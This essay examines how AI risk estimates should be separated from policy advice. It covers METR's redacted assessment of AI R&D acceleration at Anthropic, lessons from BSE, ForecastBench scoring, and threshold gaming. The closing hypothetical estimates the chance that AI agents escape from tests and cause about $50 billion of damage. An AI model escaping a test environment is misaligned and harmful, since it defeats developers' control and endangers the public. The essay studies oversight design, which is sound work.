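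Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable worry, particularly for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly. But the redactions mean the public must trust METR, which wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models.

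On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the announcement, which appeared in a filing required before the company could sell shares to the public. Anthropic said the decision reflected its expectations about future models and how fast it was progressing overall, not its observations of current models. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

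The policy allows Anthropic to rely on expectations, and a warning that comes only after research has sped up may be too late. Critics might still see this reliance as a way to avoid admitting what had already happened, and outsiders can't measure a company's expectations the way they can measure a model. Anthropic would make its expectations easier to check if it published its forecast of the next year's test scores, so that anyone could later compare it with the results.

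A single cut-off also works badly for such an uncertain quantity. If the plausible range runs from 1.1 to 2.9, the difference between central estimates of 1.97 and 2.03 matters little, yet only the second crosses the threshold. Anthropic could instead have agreed to act once it saw at least a 30% chance that the true factor was two or more. A company with a central estimate just below two would probably have met that condition in August.

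### Keeping the estimate apart from the advice

Anthropic estimated its own acceleration, wrote the rule about it, and decided whether the rule applied. Governments have learned to be wary of giving one group all three roles.

In 1988 the British government asked a committee under the zoologist Richard Southwood to advise it on BSE, a new brain disease in cattle. The committee recommended precautions and reported that the disease was most unlikely to harm people, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Southwood later told a journalist that the committee had considered recommending a ban on cattle brains in all human food, but had ruled this out because the agriculture ministry already found its other proposals drastic. The committee's advice therefore depended partly on what it thought officials would accept.

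The agriculture ministry was responsible for both food safety and farmers' prosperity. For years, ministers and officials repeated the committee's reassurance and left out its warning. In 1996 the government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal disease from infected beef. The disease has since killed 178 people in Britain. The European Union responded by creating the European Food Safety Authority, which has estimated risks since 2002, while the European Commission and member governments decide what to do about them. Scientists on the authority's panels can publish a minority opinion alongside the main one.

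Separating risk estimates from policy recommendations makes pressure easier to detect, though nobody has shown with a proper comparison that it makes the estimates more accurate. When one committee produces both, an outsider who reads weak advice can't tell whether the committee saw little danger or expected ministers to object. With two documents, anyone can see whether the estimate was low or the government decided to accept the risk.

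METR did something similar on a small scale. It published its best estimate, said that its team wasn't unanimous, and gave the range of results that wouldn't have surprised it. Cotra works at METR, but she argued on her own blog that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She said that she had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, and that the opinions were hers alone.

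Recorded dissent is of little use if people who read only the summary never see it. The 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq included dissents, but the public version made the case sound stronger. A minority view should therefore appear on the first page, with its numerical forecast. But if every panellist attaches a personal opinion, a minister can easily find one that supports what they already wanted to do.

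### Keeping score in public

A government that has to respond to forecasts needs to know whose forecasts deserve a response. Public scores of forecasters' accuracy can help, and they now cover AI systems as well as people. AI forecasters could be especially useful to governments because they can cheaply forecast the answers to thousands of questions and update those forecasts every day.

The best-known scoreboard for AI forecasting systems is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have memorised the answers. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The gap between the superforecasters and Cassi AI's system could easily be due to chance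 (p = 0.41). The institute thought the results fitted a tie better than a win for the AI systems.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing ever-improving AI systems with human forecasts it had collected in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn of 2026. Until those can be scored, ForecastBench supports only the claim that AI has about caught up with the superforecasters of 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* used a different measure, which put the best AI systems at about 31 points in July 2026 and the top professional forecasters at 36. It expected AI to catch up in about six months.

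The scoreboard can also reward the wrong skill. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the current market price before they answer, so anyone who copies the price will do well. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August 11, counting AI systems and groups of people, had reliably beaten the price. At least 442 had done worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it.

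An AI risk office that copied the consensus could also score well for years. Officials need such an office most when the consensus is wrong, as it was in 2022 about how fast AI would improve. A better test is how much more accurate a forecaster is than the consensus, so the office should record the consensus on the day of each forecast.

Ranking forecasters can also reward exaggeration. Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score, but it can still give her a better-than-even chance of beating an honest rival on a single question. It can therefore be a sensible strategy if only the winner gets a contract or a headline. To avoid this, a government should pay for good average scores over many questions, regardless of rank.

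Publishing its mistakes also exposes a forecasting office to bad press. When the OBR released its 2026 review, the broadcaster GB News ran a headline about an "OBR blunder" (Sledge, 2026, *Rachel Reeves under pressure as UK borrowing £60BILLION higher than first thought*). Part of the gap between forecast and actual borrowing came from spending that a new government chose after the forecast. An office that fears such headlines might make its forecasts vaguer, which is a good reason for the law to require numerical forecasts and a yearly review.

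### Once a number costs money

Binding rules solve much of the uptake problem, but they also give people a reason to try to influence the forecast. When a forecast has no consequences, few people outside the field care whether it is 9% or 11%. If a costly law takes effect at 10%, companies will hire experts to argue for 9%, and campaigners will hire others to argue for 11%.

Eurozone governments have faced this incentive for decades, because EU rules limit their deficits to 3% of GDP. Frankel and Schreger found that governments' forecasts were especially optimistic when the deficit was already above the limit. These governments kept predicting a rapid improvement that didn't come. The rule gave them more reason to forecast improvement, because doing so let them put off spending cuts or tax rises.

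People can also change the rule instead of the number. Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated research before its August report, according to the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026). It may have had good reasons, since a company should fix a definition it finds unworkable, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a threshold to improve it or to avoid it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects any leading AI company whose model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless to change the threshold or find another way around it. He would also expect the companies to act if a model was obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. If he's right, the thresholds don't bind companies much in either direction, and their decisions depend on the judgement of the people in charge.

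Anthropic had conflicting incentives. Meeting a safety threshold may bring obligations and worry regulators, but faster progress may attract investors, and the company was about to sell shares. Making the announcement in a filing was one safeguard. American law makes companies liable for misleading statements in such filings, so Anthropic had more to lose from a false claim there than in a blog post.

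Controlling access to evidence gives a company another form of influence. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an earlier and lighter review of a different part of the August report, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The company removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a reviewer who depends on a company's permission has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the November investigation and endorses a journalist's suggestion that Congress should subpoena the company to see the rest.

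Consequences that rise gradually with the estimated risk reduce the incentive to cheat. Suppose a company faces a $1 billion cost if the official estimate reaches 10%, and none below that. Lowering the estimate from 11% to 9% saves it the whole billion. If each percentage point of risk instead costs it $100 million, the same reduction saves only $200 million. The company will still argue for a lower estimate, but it has much less to gain. Gradual rules are harder to write, and some measures, such as halting a training run, can't be done partially.

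### An illustration: a national AI risk office

The following hypothetical design combines the five arrangements in one small office that answers to a national parliament. All its numbers are invented.

After the attack on Hugging Face, a minister asks the office whether developers should have to pass an outside inspection before they test AI agents. To answer, three teams separately estimate the chance that agents escape from a test within two years and cause about $50 billion of damage, with and without compulsory inspections. The inspections would cost $1 billion over those two years.

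| Team | Risk without inspections | Risk with inspections | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 3% | $3 billion |
| B | 6% | 2% | $2 billion |
| C | 2% | 1% | $0.5 billion |

Parliament agreed on the trigger before anyone saw these figures. If the middle estimate of the saving exceeds the cost, the minister has 60 days to propose the inspections or tell Parliament in writing why not. Here the middle estimate is $2 billion, so he must do one or the other. Because the decision remains his, companies have less reason to fight over the forecast than they would under an automatic law. A smaller saving would trigger a cheaper measure, such as compulsory reports of escapes.

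The office prints all three estimates on the first page. The inspections aren't worth their cost by Team C's figures, and the minister may side with Team C if he says openly that he is doing so. A separate unit sets out the policy options, and nobody who works on the estimates may join it. Opposition parties choose a third of the office's questions each year.

All three teams have the legal power to demand evidence from developers. A company may ask the office to keep trade secrets out of the public version, but not to remove a conclusion. A parliamentary committee with security clearance reads the full text. Parliament fixes the office's budget for seven years, and the government needs the committee's consent to appoint or dismiss the office's director.

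The teams also forecast 60 smaller events a year, such as how many escapes developers will report by June. An AI system answers the same questions for comparison. Every spring the office publishes everyone's average score, how far each improved on the consensus, and which misses came from a change of policy. After a few years the minister can see whether Team C's low estimates come from good judgement or a habit of expecting nothing to happen, at least for events common enough to count.

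Companies that can't influence the probability estimates would probably try to lower the damage estimate instead. If they persuaded the office that an escape would cause $20 billion of damage instead of $50 billion, Team B's expected saving would fall to $0.8 billion and the minister would no longer have to answer. The teams should therefore estimate the damage as independently as they estimate the probabilities.
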